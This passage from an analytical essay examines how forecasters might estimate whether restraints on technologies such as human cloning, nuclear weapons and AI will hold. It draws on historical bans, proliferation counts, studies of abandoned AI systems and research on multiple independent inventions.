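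Sotos then lets the number of actors grow. Growth of 1 percent a year shortens a median survival time of 600 years to about 190, and one of 35 years to about 30. A rising hazard therefore shortens long forecasts the most, but fast growth can also shorten a short one considerably, which is a concern for AI if the cost of training keeps falling.

His assumption that actors decide independently does not fit cloning well. Greely suggests that He Jiankui's prison sentence for editing embryos may have frightened off some scientists, or made them more careful about where they work. A healthy cloned child might encourage others. Cloning is also still so inefficient that the number of capable actors is growing slowly at best, although companies that clone animals say their methods keep getting safer and more effective.

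The table gives the chance that the cloning restraint survives for various further periods. The last row shows the chances if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the restraint's age. By Ord's method, these are the squares of the figures in the first row.

| Assumptions | 10 more years | 30 more years | 100 more years | 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts in 1996, flat prior | 75% | 50% | 23% | 3% |
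| Clock starts in 1996, prior proportional to h^(−1/2) | 87% | 71% | 48% | 17% |
| Clock starts in 2013, flat prior | 57% | 30% | 12% | 1% |
| Clock starts in 1996, rising hazard, flat prior | 56% | 25% | 5% | under 0.1% |

In all four rows, the restraint is more likely than not to last another ten years, but more likely than not to end within a hundred. Over thirty years, the assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether it will last.

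### Bans that supposedly lasted for centuries

Longer records would help, but the details are doubtful in the three cases that people who discuss successful restraint often cite: guns in Tokugawa Japan, printing in the Ottoman Empire and seafaring in imperial China. If societies really did refuse such useful technologies for centuries, very low hazard rates would be much easier to believe.

The Technium describes a century-long Japanese ban on guns, but "ban" is probably the wrong word. The shogunate licensed gunmakers and limited who could own guns, but villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops. The use of guns in war did decline, but the country was at peace for most of the period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to restraint and how much to lack of need.

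For Ottoman printing, Sandberg repeats the dates 1423 to 1727. The first date must be a mistake, since it predates Gutenberg's press, and other accounts usually start the ban in the 1480s. More importantly, he reports little evidence of a comprehensive ban. The story may owe more to Europeans trying to explain the empire's supposed backwardness than to Ottoman policy and the printing business, which were both complicated. Jewish, Armenian and Greek printers all worked in Istanbul during the supposed ban. At most, then, the case concerns printing by Muslims or in Arabic script, which is much narrower than stopping all printing.

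The Chinese case covers the longest period and is perhaps the least continuous. The Technium lists a three-century Ming ban on exploration ships, which is longer than the Ming dynasty lasted. Sandberg dates the sea bans from 1371 to 1727, well into the next dynasty. He explains that officials meant these policies to suppress piracy and rebellion and to control tributary trade, and that the reasons and strictness changed over time. The Ming court evidently had no general objection to large ships, since it sent out Zheng He's great fleets in the early fifteenth century, while the restrictions on private trade were in place.

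Whether a ban was continuous has a large effect on the estimate. If China kept a single ban in place for 356 years and then dropped it, the hazard rate is one failure in 356 years, or 0.28 percent a year, and a similar ban would have a 76 percent chance of lasting a century. If the ban instead lapsed four times in that period and officials revived it after the first three, the rate is four times as high and the chance falls to about 32 percent. The number four is invented, and a historian would have to supply the real one before anyone could use the case in a calculation. Until then, a forecaster should calculate the estimate with and without these bans, and be wary of any conclusion that depends on including them.

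### Time frames in arguments about AI

Arguments about AI often involve the same choice of window, usually without stating it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who believe continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about history. They think three questions divide the camps: which time frames are appropriate for technological predictions, whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

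The time frames people choose vary enormously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single curve of growing order that starts just after the Big Bang and reaches a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years. Fisher and Severini say that the firmest skeptics, many of them in mainstream academic fields, often refuse to discuss longer periods because too much of the discussion would be guesswork. People who accept long periods have developed their own methods and vocabulary, so the two groups have trouble even arguing with each other.

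People who take the long view can still disagree about where a trend is heading. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that technological growth follows S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Both can fit their curves to the past, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it starts to bend. Modis once fitted an S-curve to a few years of data on early internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72 percent of people. He presented the figure as a rough notion, and American use later passed 90 percent, so the early data were a poor guide to the ceiling.

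Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, particularly those who claim certainty. That seems fair for claims of certainty, which require a pattern to hold without interruption over a very long time. But choosing a short window also affects the conclusion. An effect that is small after ten years may be very large after thirty, so Acemoglu's modest estimate and a transformationalist's dramatic one could both be correct. Similarly, someone who says governments could hold back AI for five years need not disagree with someone who says they could not do so for a century.

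Fisher and Severini also think that answers to these questions can't be proven scientifically. No experiment could show that ten years is the right period to consider. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because people usually make forecasts to inform a decision, and the decision makes some periods more relevant than others.

### Setting the window

A forecaster should choose the main window to suit the decision at hand. If a government wants to know whether a restraint will last long enough to complete a ten-year safety programme, the window is ten years, and the restraint's prospects over five centuries are irrelevant. If the worry is a harm that would be just as bad whenever it came, a decade is too short, and the forecaster should admit how little anyone can learn from any record about the longer period. As with counterfactual dates, the forecaster should fix the window and its starting point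 before looking at the outcomes of past cases.

The forecaster should then show the results for at least two other windows, preferably one much shorter and one much longer. Suppose a health ministry is planning its rules on reproductive medicine for the next thirty years and asks whether the restraint on human cloning will hold. Counting from 1996, the probability that it will is 50 to 71 percent, depending on the prior. The ministry should also see that the probability is 75 to 87 percent for ten years and 23 to 48 percent for a hundred, and that counting from 2013 would lower all of these figures.

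## Choosing how finely to describe the technology

During the Cold War the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft and gave up. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to cost and concern about risk. This is a clear case of people declining a technology if the technology is described as "nuclear-powered aircraft", but the case hardly matters if the description is "new sources of power", because industrial societies were always likely to find more of those whatever they decided about one aircraft.

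How finely we describe a technology affects the answer because a broad function can usually be achieved in many ways, and only one has to succeed. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying. Suppose that each had an independent 10 percent chance of working by some date. The chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9^21, or 89 percent, but the chance for any particular one would still be 10 percent. Someone who thought human flight nearly certain and someone who thought a given flying machine unlikely could therefore both be right.

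The calculation assumes that each method succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all 21 had needed the same missing part, they would have succeeded or failed together, and the chance of flight would have been 10 percent, the same as for any single method. A ban on flying would similarly affect all the methods at once, while a ban on one machine would leave the other 20 open. A broad function is therefore hard to stop mainly when the obstacles, including legal ones, affect only some of the ways to achieve it.

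### Large-scale and small-scale history

Historians have run into this problem too. In 1988 Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing on whether technology shapes history as an independent force. The views ranged from business historians who explained the structure of modern firms by their technology to labour historians who described workers blunting, changing or rejecting the machines that managers brought in. Misa's main finding was that the scale of a study mattered more to its conclusion than the writer's discipline. Writers who covered whole societies and long periods gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied particular people and decisions did not.

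A forecaster who collects cases from histories of world energy will therefore find few technologies that people refused, while one who uses factory archives will find many. The choice of sources partly determines the result, even though neither collection is wrong.

Misa proposed working at a middle level. According to a review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, he thought that determinist claims fail at the micro level but that large trends can't be seen there. He recommended studying institutions between the firm and the market, or between the individual and the state. Professional bodies and industry associations would be examples. This level is useful for forecasting because such institutions often make or enforce the rules in question.

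Heilbroner's essay is a good example of the macro view. He believed that technology advances in a fixed sequence, so a society can't reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence he cited simultaneous invention, the scarcity of sudden leaps (nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700), and the willingness of many scientists to predict general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

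He expected such an order because people can't build a technology until they have both the knowledge and the industrial skill it requires. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. A useful engine required large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries then had to adapt their own products and processes.

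Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he warned that any sequence can look necessary once it has happened. His stages are all very broad. He noted that modern forecasters try to predict scientific avenues or technological functions, not whether specific machines will be feasible, and he said he was not offering a timetable. He also left room for choice within the sequence. Manufacturers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system took hold only in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. His argument is therefore decent support for the view that broad capabilities arrive in a rough order, but poor support for the claim that nobody can delay one of them or prevent a particular machine.

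The historian Thomas Hughes argued that age matters as well as scale, because social choices best explain how young technological systems behave, while determinism better explains mature ones. He called the inertia that large systems acquire *technological momentum*. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave American cities as an example in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. After Americans had built spread-out cities for cars, it became hard to create dense centres for pedestrians.

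If Hughes is right, a restriction has a better chance before people have invested money and careers in a system. But Dafoe suspects that many claims overstate how open the early choices were, because some technologies were more viable than their rivals. More early investment in electric cars might have brought them forward by five or ten years, or changed little.

### Military-economic adaptationism

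In 2015 Dafoe argued that both camps could be right, because people have real choices at a small scale, while at a large scale competition limits which choices last. He compared the dispute to one about waves. Scientists who study wind and thrown stones can explain the ripples on the water. Someone else notices that the sea rises and falls with the moon's position but can't explain why. The scientists would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

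Dafoe calls his proposed mechanism for history *military-economic adaptationism*. When a new technology appears, each group can adopt it or ignore it for whatever reasons it likes. But a way of life needs resources to survive, and more to spread. If one group uses the technology to produce more or fight better, it gains resources and can put pressure on its neighbours. They must adopt the technology too or risk losing their resources to the groups that have it. Over time, most of the societies that remain are ones that use the technology, including some whose members would have preferred not to.

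This can work even if wars are rare, because leaders who expect to lose one may adopt the technology in advance. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. This also helps explain why small-scale studies miss the effect. A historian who follows a few engineers for five years will probably see no invasion, and will record the engineers' fear of one as an ideology.

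His main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted guns and limited contact with foreigners for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with a larger force. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese had forgotten how to make guns, since Japan still had licensed gunmakers, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. Japan had fallen far behind in ships and artillery, and it could keep its policies only until a stronger power decided to interfere. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a society on the Asian steppe would have had much less time.

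Dafoe takes an economic example from Hughes's work on electricity. Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its ideas of local democracy, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already created the board that built the national grid in 1926, so cost probably mattered more than the war.

The theory makes several testable predictions. Societies should converge more on what technologies do than on how they look, because a weak army leaves a society vulnerable to competitors and an unusual bicycle design doesn't. Refusals should last longest where rivals are distant or weak, and should be rarer over centuries than over decades. A technology that gives its users little advantage should remain optional indefinitely. Researchers can check some of these predictions with statistical tests of competition between states.

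The theory should fail, or at least work slowly, where competition is weak, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. It should also fail where a good substitute exists, where the main rivals agree to hold back and can check on one another, or where a dominant power punishes anyone who adopts the technology. These exceptions are reasonable, but they could explain away almost any counterexample, so a forecaster should decide whether an exception applies before looking at what happened.

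### Nuclear weapons with three denominators

If military advantage settled the matter, nuclear weapons ought to have spread widely. Whether they did depends on the denominator.

Counting the atomic bomb as a single technology gives one case and one success, in 1945. That success probably did not depend on the American decision alone. Physicists learned in 1939 that a fission chain reaction could work. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that scientists in Britain, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States then tried to alert their governments. All five countries began small exploratory programmes. If each had had an independent 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of building a bomb by 1960, the chance of at least one bomb would have been 83 percent. The programmes were not really independent, since Britain joined the American project and Soviet spies stole information from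 it, but several governments had begun exploring the possibility at about the same time.

Counting national programmes gives a different impression. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes and says that they abandoned most of them. The third denominator is all states. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine nuclear-armed countries today, about 5 percent of the total.

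All three descriptions are accurate. People who say nobody could have stopped nuclear weapons are usually thinking of the first, and people who say the world mostly refused them are thinking of the second or third.

The middle count is the hardest to establish, because governments hide these programmes and scholars disagree about what qualifies as one. In *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) date each weapons programme from when the country's highest decision maker authorised it. Where they can't establish that date, they use the year in which suspicious activity noticeably increased. They count 21 countries, leaving out Australia, which took part in Britain's programme but had none of its own, and Egypt, which never obtained the large reactors it needed to produce plutonium.

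Jo and Gartzke also note which countries Ariel Levite's wider coding adds. It counts Egypt and states such as Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland as having tried to get nuclear weapons and given up. It also includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up. Romania is listed as an addition, although it is already on Jo and Gartzke's own list. With Romania counted only once, the two lists together contain 34 countries, which is within Maas's range.

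Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, distinguishes exploring a weapons programme from launching one. He finds that 31 countries at least explored a programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons, although another published summary of the same paper gives 16 launches.

The table compares the counts. The ten countries that built nuclear weapons are the nine that have them today and South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Jo and Gartzke finished their codebook in September 2006, a month before North Korea's first test, so the table adds North Korea to the nine successes in their data.

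| What one counts | Cases | Acquired weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology, anywhere | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Countries that launched a programme (Bleek) | 17, or 16 | 10 | 59%, or 63% |
| Countries with an authorised programme (Jo and Gartzke) | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Countries that at least explored one (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Jo and Gartzke's list plus Levite's additions | 34 | 10, or 13 with inherited weapons | 29%, or 38% |
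| All countries in Jo and Gartzke's capability data | 192 | 10 | 5% |

Bleek counts 31 countries that explored nuclear weapons. Most of them never got the weapons, but most of the 17 that launched a programme did. Maas's claim about abandonment is therefore true of the larger group, which includes states that only considered a programme, but it may be false of serious attempts. The 31 countries are the relevant class for forecasting whether governments can be talked out of an idea, and the 17 are the relevant class for forecasting whether they stop after committing themselves.

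Smaller decisions matter too. In Jo and Gartzke's data, India, Yugoslavia and Iran each stopped its programme and later restarted it. By the time of the codebook, 11 of the 21 countries had ended their programmes for good, but if we count each start as a separate programme, 14 of 24 had ended. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Jo and Gartzke treat it as a nuclear state only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly.

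Not every weapons programme that ended is an example of restraint. Germany and Japan stopped because they lost a war. Excluding them raises the share of Jo and Gartzke's countries that acquired weapons from just under half (10 of 21) to just over half (10 of 19). Romania's programme ended after the Ceauşescu regime collapsed. Argentina and Brazil gave theirs up together in 1990, which fits Maas's idea of restraint much better.

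Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that scholars rarely check whether their findings hold when these ambiguous dates are coded differently. The check matters because so few countries have built nuclear weapons that recoding a handful of events can change a study's conclusions, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

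Nuclear weapons give Dafoe's theory mixed support. They provide a military advantage, yet most states have none. Many states never had the ability to build them, but by one count 31 countries developed that capacity between 1939 and 2012, and only ten of them built an arsenal. A better defence of the theory is that competition sometimes favoured abstaining. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities under outside pressure. An ally's arsenal can substitute for a state's own, and the harm from sanctions can outweigh the benefits of a bomb. The theory allows for both exceptions, but they mean that competition predicts the existence of nuclear weapons much better than it predicts which states will have them.

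In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be as many as 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. That same year the Defense Department estimated that eight more countries could join the existing four, as Knox and Squassoni recount. By the end of 1979 there were seven on Jo and Gartzke's coding, or eight if India's 1974 explosion counts. The gap counts against the idea that the first bomb made wide proliferation inevitable, though it is not simply a forecasting error, since Kennedy was describing a possibility and officials may have acted partly because of such warnings. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls today's total "hardly inevitable" and points out that the NPT began without effective verification and without France, China or several states that had active weapons programmes.

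Forecasts about individual countries eventually did better. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller thinks the intelligence agencies learned from their early failures. Most countries were not seeking weapons, so an analyst could have scored well by usually answering no. Even so, the analysts were assessing named governments and could find out when they were wrong, unlike anyone forecasting the fate of "nuclear technology".

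### Why organisations abandon AI systems

AI also looks different at different scales. In Dafoe's macro account of its history, researchers had the idea of training neural networks by gradient descent long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. He thinks that once computing became very cheap, someone was bound to find the methods that worked, because any doctoral student could experiment. At the micro scale, organisations drop AI systems for many ordinary reasons.

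In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic work, journalism and industry reports for those reasons and sorted what they found into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people involved or affected, difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. They then looked for real cases in two places.

One source was a public, crowdsourced repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 had a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped" in the field describing the response. Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these, either because they did not involve an AI system or because the organisation had only updated the system or had brought it back, which left 91. In 77 of the 91 cases (85 percent), the organisation abandoned the system after deploying it. Ethical concerns contributed to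 81 of the 91.

The other source was an anonymous survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, 5 that the organisation continued although the respondent thought it should have stopped, and 23 that it continued with good reason. Many of the abandoned systems never reached users. Among the 17 systems that were abandoned or that respondents thought should have been, difficulties in development came up in 14 cases, including data that nobody could label properly and models that did not perform well enough. Organisational dynamics and limited resources came up in 9 cases each, and ethical concerns in only 3.

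The repository exists to record harm, so ethics predictably dominates there. The survey includes less publicised failures, but it is small, and its respondents chose which projects to report. Neither source shows what share of AI projects organisations abandon, but together they suggest that organisations often drop a particular system without anyone objecting to AI, and that public controversies are a poor guide to the usual reasons.

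The work a system did also often continues after an organisation abandons it. Three respondents said it was cheaper or easier to get the work done outside the organisation, including one whose organisation had tried to build its own large language model. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. The hiring company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software. Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, and publicly cited only the cost of keeping it running. The withdrawal had no visible effect on the spread of language models.

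The 91 cases are refusals of particular systems by particular organisations, so someone who wants to show that society can refuse AI should not cite them as 91 refusals of AI. But if the question is whether a hospital or a police force will give up a system it has already bought, someone who thinks AI is inevitable cannot dismiss them.

### Matching the description to the restriction

A forecaster can settle most disputes over granularity by describing the technology at the level where the proposed restriction would act. The forecaster first writes down what the rule would forbid and whom it would bind, then looks for past cases that involve similar activities and actors.

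If a city proposes to ban its police from using face recognition, the relevant cases are public bodies giving up particular systems. The worldwide spread of face recognition has little bearing on whether the city's police will comply. If a treaty would ban its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, the unit of comparison is the national programme, and the forecaster should say whether exploratory work counts. If governments propose a worldwide halt to training AI models above a certain amount of computing power, the unit is a method of building AI, across all developers able to use it. A cancelled chatbot is too narrow a comparison, because other companies remained free to build chatbots. "Intelligence" or "computing" is too broad, because the rule would not restrict most of either.

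The description should also include the number of actors. The United States dropped its plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles, but it could not be sure that other countries would do the same, and in 2018 Russia announced that it was developing one. The American case therefore counts as stopping the technology in a forecast about one government, but not in a forecast about the world.

Sometimes a rule restricts something narrower than what its supporters want to prevent. For instance, they may want to restrict large training runs to keep a dangerous capability from existing. The forecaster then needs two estimates: the chance that the rule holds, and the chance that, while it holds, nobody reaches the capability by a permitted route. Suppose the first is 70 percent over ten years and the second is 40 percent. There is then a 28 percent chance that the rule holds and the capability stays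 out of reach for the whole decade. There is a 42 percent chance that the rule holds but developers reach the capability by another route, perhaps years later than they would have without the rule. The forecaster should estimate that delay separately.

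## What records of successful inventions show

Once a forecaster has chosen an outcome, a time window and a level of description, successful inventions are the easiest cases to collect, because they leave behind patents and disputes over who was first. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office a few hours before that of his rival, Elisha Gray. If Bell had given up, the world would apparently have had telephones at about the same time anyway. People who believe that inventions arrive when conditions are right, whoever the inventor is, rely heavily on coincidences like this one.

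### Lists of independent discoveries

Ogburn and Thomas, the sociologists who asked about the steamboat, published the best-known list of such coincidences in 1922, with 148 entries ranging from calculus to the sewing machine. They compiled it largely from histories of science, so most entries are mathematical results or scientific discoveries. The final group, for practical machines, has only 13 entries. Proving a theorem requires no factory or licence, so the list is less relevant to technologies that governments might restrict.

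Ogburn and Thomas required only that the discoverers worked independently, so some entries cover long periods, although people often describe them as simultaneous discoveries. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and the three botanists who share his entry followed in 1900. Another entry lists five people for the same method of calculating logarithms, the first in 1624 and the last in 1806. Such cases support the arrival claim, because someone else did make the same discovery, but they are evidence against the timing claim. Without Mendel, the world might have waited another 35 years for a discovery that was already within reach.

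Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. He went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made (the passage is reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work). On this view, single discoveries are the exception and need explaining. Part of his evidence was that scientists worry so much about priority. They do so, in the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of the argument, because they know that someone else would soon have made the discovery.

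Publication usually ends the search for a discovery. After Darwin and Wallace announced natural selection, nobody had much chance of discovering it independently. Merton could therefore say of any discovery made by only one person that its author had forestalled the others. Secret discoveries provide a fairer test. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. This is good evidence for Merton, but one chemist's case doesn't show how often secret discoveries are made again.

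In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) himself wrote that inevitability "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many other people worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was criticising funders who wanted to avoid paying twice for the same research. He warned that if they supported only one team or very few, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Legal restrictions and stigma can also reduce the number of people working on a problem, so his warning is a reason to think that they can delay discoveries.

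### Potter's count of important inventions

A list of duplicated discoveries, however long, cannot show how common duplication is. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 duplicated discoveries but did not count the ones that nobody duplicated, so the 148 could be 74% of all discoveries (if there were 200) or less than 0.1% (if there were 200,000). To estimate a rate, a researcher has to choose a sample of discoveries first and then look for duplicates.

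In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, examined how often other people had come up with or worked on the same major inventions. He started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is meant to include only those with a profound, global and lasting effect, and kept the roughly 190 from 1800 to 1970. He then looked for three kinds of duplicate: descriptions of the same basic idea, serious efforts to build it, and successes or near successes. He counted descriptions and failed efforts only if the concept could plausibly have worked.

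Potter also tried to exclude copied inventions. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber, so Potter did not treat their work as independent. He generally accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent, and he did not exclude an inventor just because the inventor might have heard of a rival.

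Potter found some kind of duplicate for 105 of the inventions (about 55 percent) and more than one success or near-success for 72 (about 38 percent). These shares varied little between types of invention, such as chemical and mechanical. He saw no clear trend over time, although the rate of multiple successes may have fallen in the twentieth century.

Potter found no duplicate for about 85 of his 190 inventions, so his figures, though high, do not support the strongest versions of the argument. The law professor Mark Lemley, for example, writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invent "almost all" significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Historians may have overlooked some failed rivals, and other inventors may have stopped when they heard that someone had succeeded. The true share of inventions with a potential replacement is therefore probably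 higher than Potter could measure, but it would have to be much higher to justify "almost all".

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much replacement capacity Potter's stricter figure of 38 percent implies. Suppose that independent successes occur at random, with an average of λ per invention during the period when rivals could overlap. Of the inventions made at least once, the share made by two or more people is then 1 − λ/(e^λ − 1). A share of 38 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.9, which gives a chance of e^(−0.9), or 41 percent, that nobody succeeds during the period. That chance is probably too high, because Potter's share is probably too low. Even so, duplication can be frequent while an invention within reach still has a substantial chance of being delayed beyond the period.

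### What counts as the same invention

The gap between 38 and 55 percent comes entirely from the definition. When Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already patented a similar idea in 1926. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his time. Potter still counts the patent as a duplicate description, because he wants to know whether someone else would have had the idea. The patent is weaker evidence for a forecaster who wants to know when a technology will exist, because more than twenty years passed before anyone made a working transistor.

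How many people invented the light bulb, and when, depends on which lamps are counted. Potter gives Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan as its independent inventors, with patents in 1880. Ogburn and Thomas name two earlier claimants, with dates of 1838 and 1846. Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, cites a history of Edison's lamp that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before him. All of these accounts can be correct, because many early bulbs worked but were impractical. The light bulb had two dozen inventors and arrived by about 1840 if any glowing electric lamp counts, but it had far fewer and arrived about forty years later if only lamps good enough to sell are included.

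The same choice can make an invention look prompt or late. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, gunsmiths were already making revolvers in the 1500s, though most people associate the weapon with the nineteenth century. Dating the revolver by its first crude version puts it fairly soon after earlier firearms, while dating it by mass production gives a delay of about three centuries. As with the counts of nuclear programmes, the forecaster should choose the version that matters for the decision. Someone worried about widespread use should date inventions by the first practical version rather than by earlier failures.

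Institutions also affect how many duplicates enter the record. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, science rewards whoever is first but lets several teams share the credit, for instance when a journal prints their papers side by side. The article also notes that some of these "paper twins" are more alike than others. In technology, a patent usually leaves only one winner. Inventors who lose the race have less reason to publish, so historians may find duplicate discoveries more easily than duplicate inventions.

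### Ordinary papers and patents

Potter's inventions were famous enough to enter Wikipedia's timeline. Clancy reviewed studies of much more ordinary work and found much lower rates. In one, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63 percent said another scientist had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5 percent.

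Other methods give similar or lower figures. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and stayed in use there. In 5.6 percent of cases, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, but some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible.

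Patents are harder to interpret. Until 2013 the American patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in these proceedings over about 16 years, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications. Clancy also made a rough estimate of how often patented inventions are later reinvented. Examiners cited about 14 percent of a large sample of patents when they rejected a later application for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and try again, so he estimates that at most 57 percent of the rejections were serious enough to end an application. Multiplying the two figures gives about 8 percent per decade. He puts little weight on this result because it is biased downward by leaving out people who searched the records and gave up, and upward by including people who adapted an existing patent.

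| What counts as a duplicate | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any independent description, effort or success (Potter) | About 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 55% |
| More than one success or near-success (Potter) | The same inventions | 38% |
| A later patent application that fails for lack of novelty, over ten years (Clancy) | American patents | Roughly 8% |
| Two papers introducing the same new term in one year (Clancy) | 3,488 terms in evolutionary medicine | 5.6% |
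| Two teams working on closely related proteins (Clancy) | Structural biology, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Another scientist finishing first (Clancy) | Research projects in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| A formal dispute over who invented first (Clancy) | About 6.3 million American patents | 0.02% |

Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If someone else has a constant 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 percent. If the 2 to 3 percent chance instead covers the two years a project takes, the range rises to 74 to 82 percent. On these figures, if the original researchers abandoned their ideas, most ordinary discoveries would not be published by anyone else within 20 years.

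More people look for important discoveries than for minor ones. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had studied received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy gives the example of an important idea with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, which would have only a 12 percent chance of going undiscovered for 20 years. He concludes that the "main trunk" of technical knowledge is robust, while the branches and twigs depend much more on chance.

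His review and Potter's count are therefore more compatible than their percentages suggest. They are also awkward for supporters of restraint, because chance is least likely to block heavily pursued ideas. The technologies that governments want to restrict are probably among these, since their importance is usually already obvious.

Clancy thinks progress is most fragile where an important idea did not look important beforehand. Potter replies that his own list includes such discoveries, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of duplication. He rightly calls this weak evidence, since he did not calculate a separate rate for these discoveries. His list also could not include an important invention that everyone has missed.

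### How long inventions wait

A high rate of duplication does not show that inventions come promptly, because several people can independently make the same discovery long after it became possible. Ogburn and Thomas name five men who discovered that ether could serve as an anaesthetic, one in 1842 and four in 1846. Yet Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) lists general anaesthesia among the clearest examples of an invention that could have come much earlier. The duplication suggests that the men were responding to something in common. This could have been a change in demand or attitudes long after the technical requirements were in place, and if attitudes can determine when an invention arrives, they can also delay it.

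To measure how long an invention took to appear once it was possible, we have to estimate when it became possible. In 1922, Ogburn asked why nobody had invented the aeroplane ten years earlier. He knew that it needed a light, powerful engine, but he doubted that anyone could describe all the other conditions well enough to date when it became possible.

In 2026 Potter tried to do this for a wide range of inventions with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. The economist Alex Tabarrok reported the results on Marginal Revolution. Most of the inventions could not have come much earlier, and people usually made useful ones quite soon after they became possible. Engines suitable for aeroplanes appeared around 1880, which made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which Tabarrok describes as only just behind the earliest feasible date.

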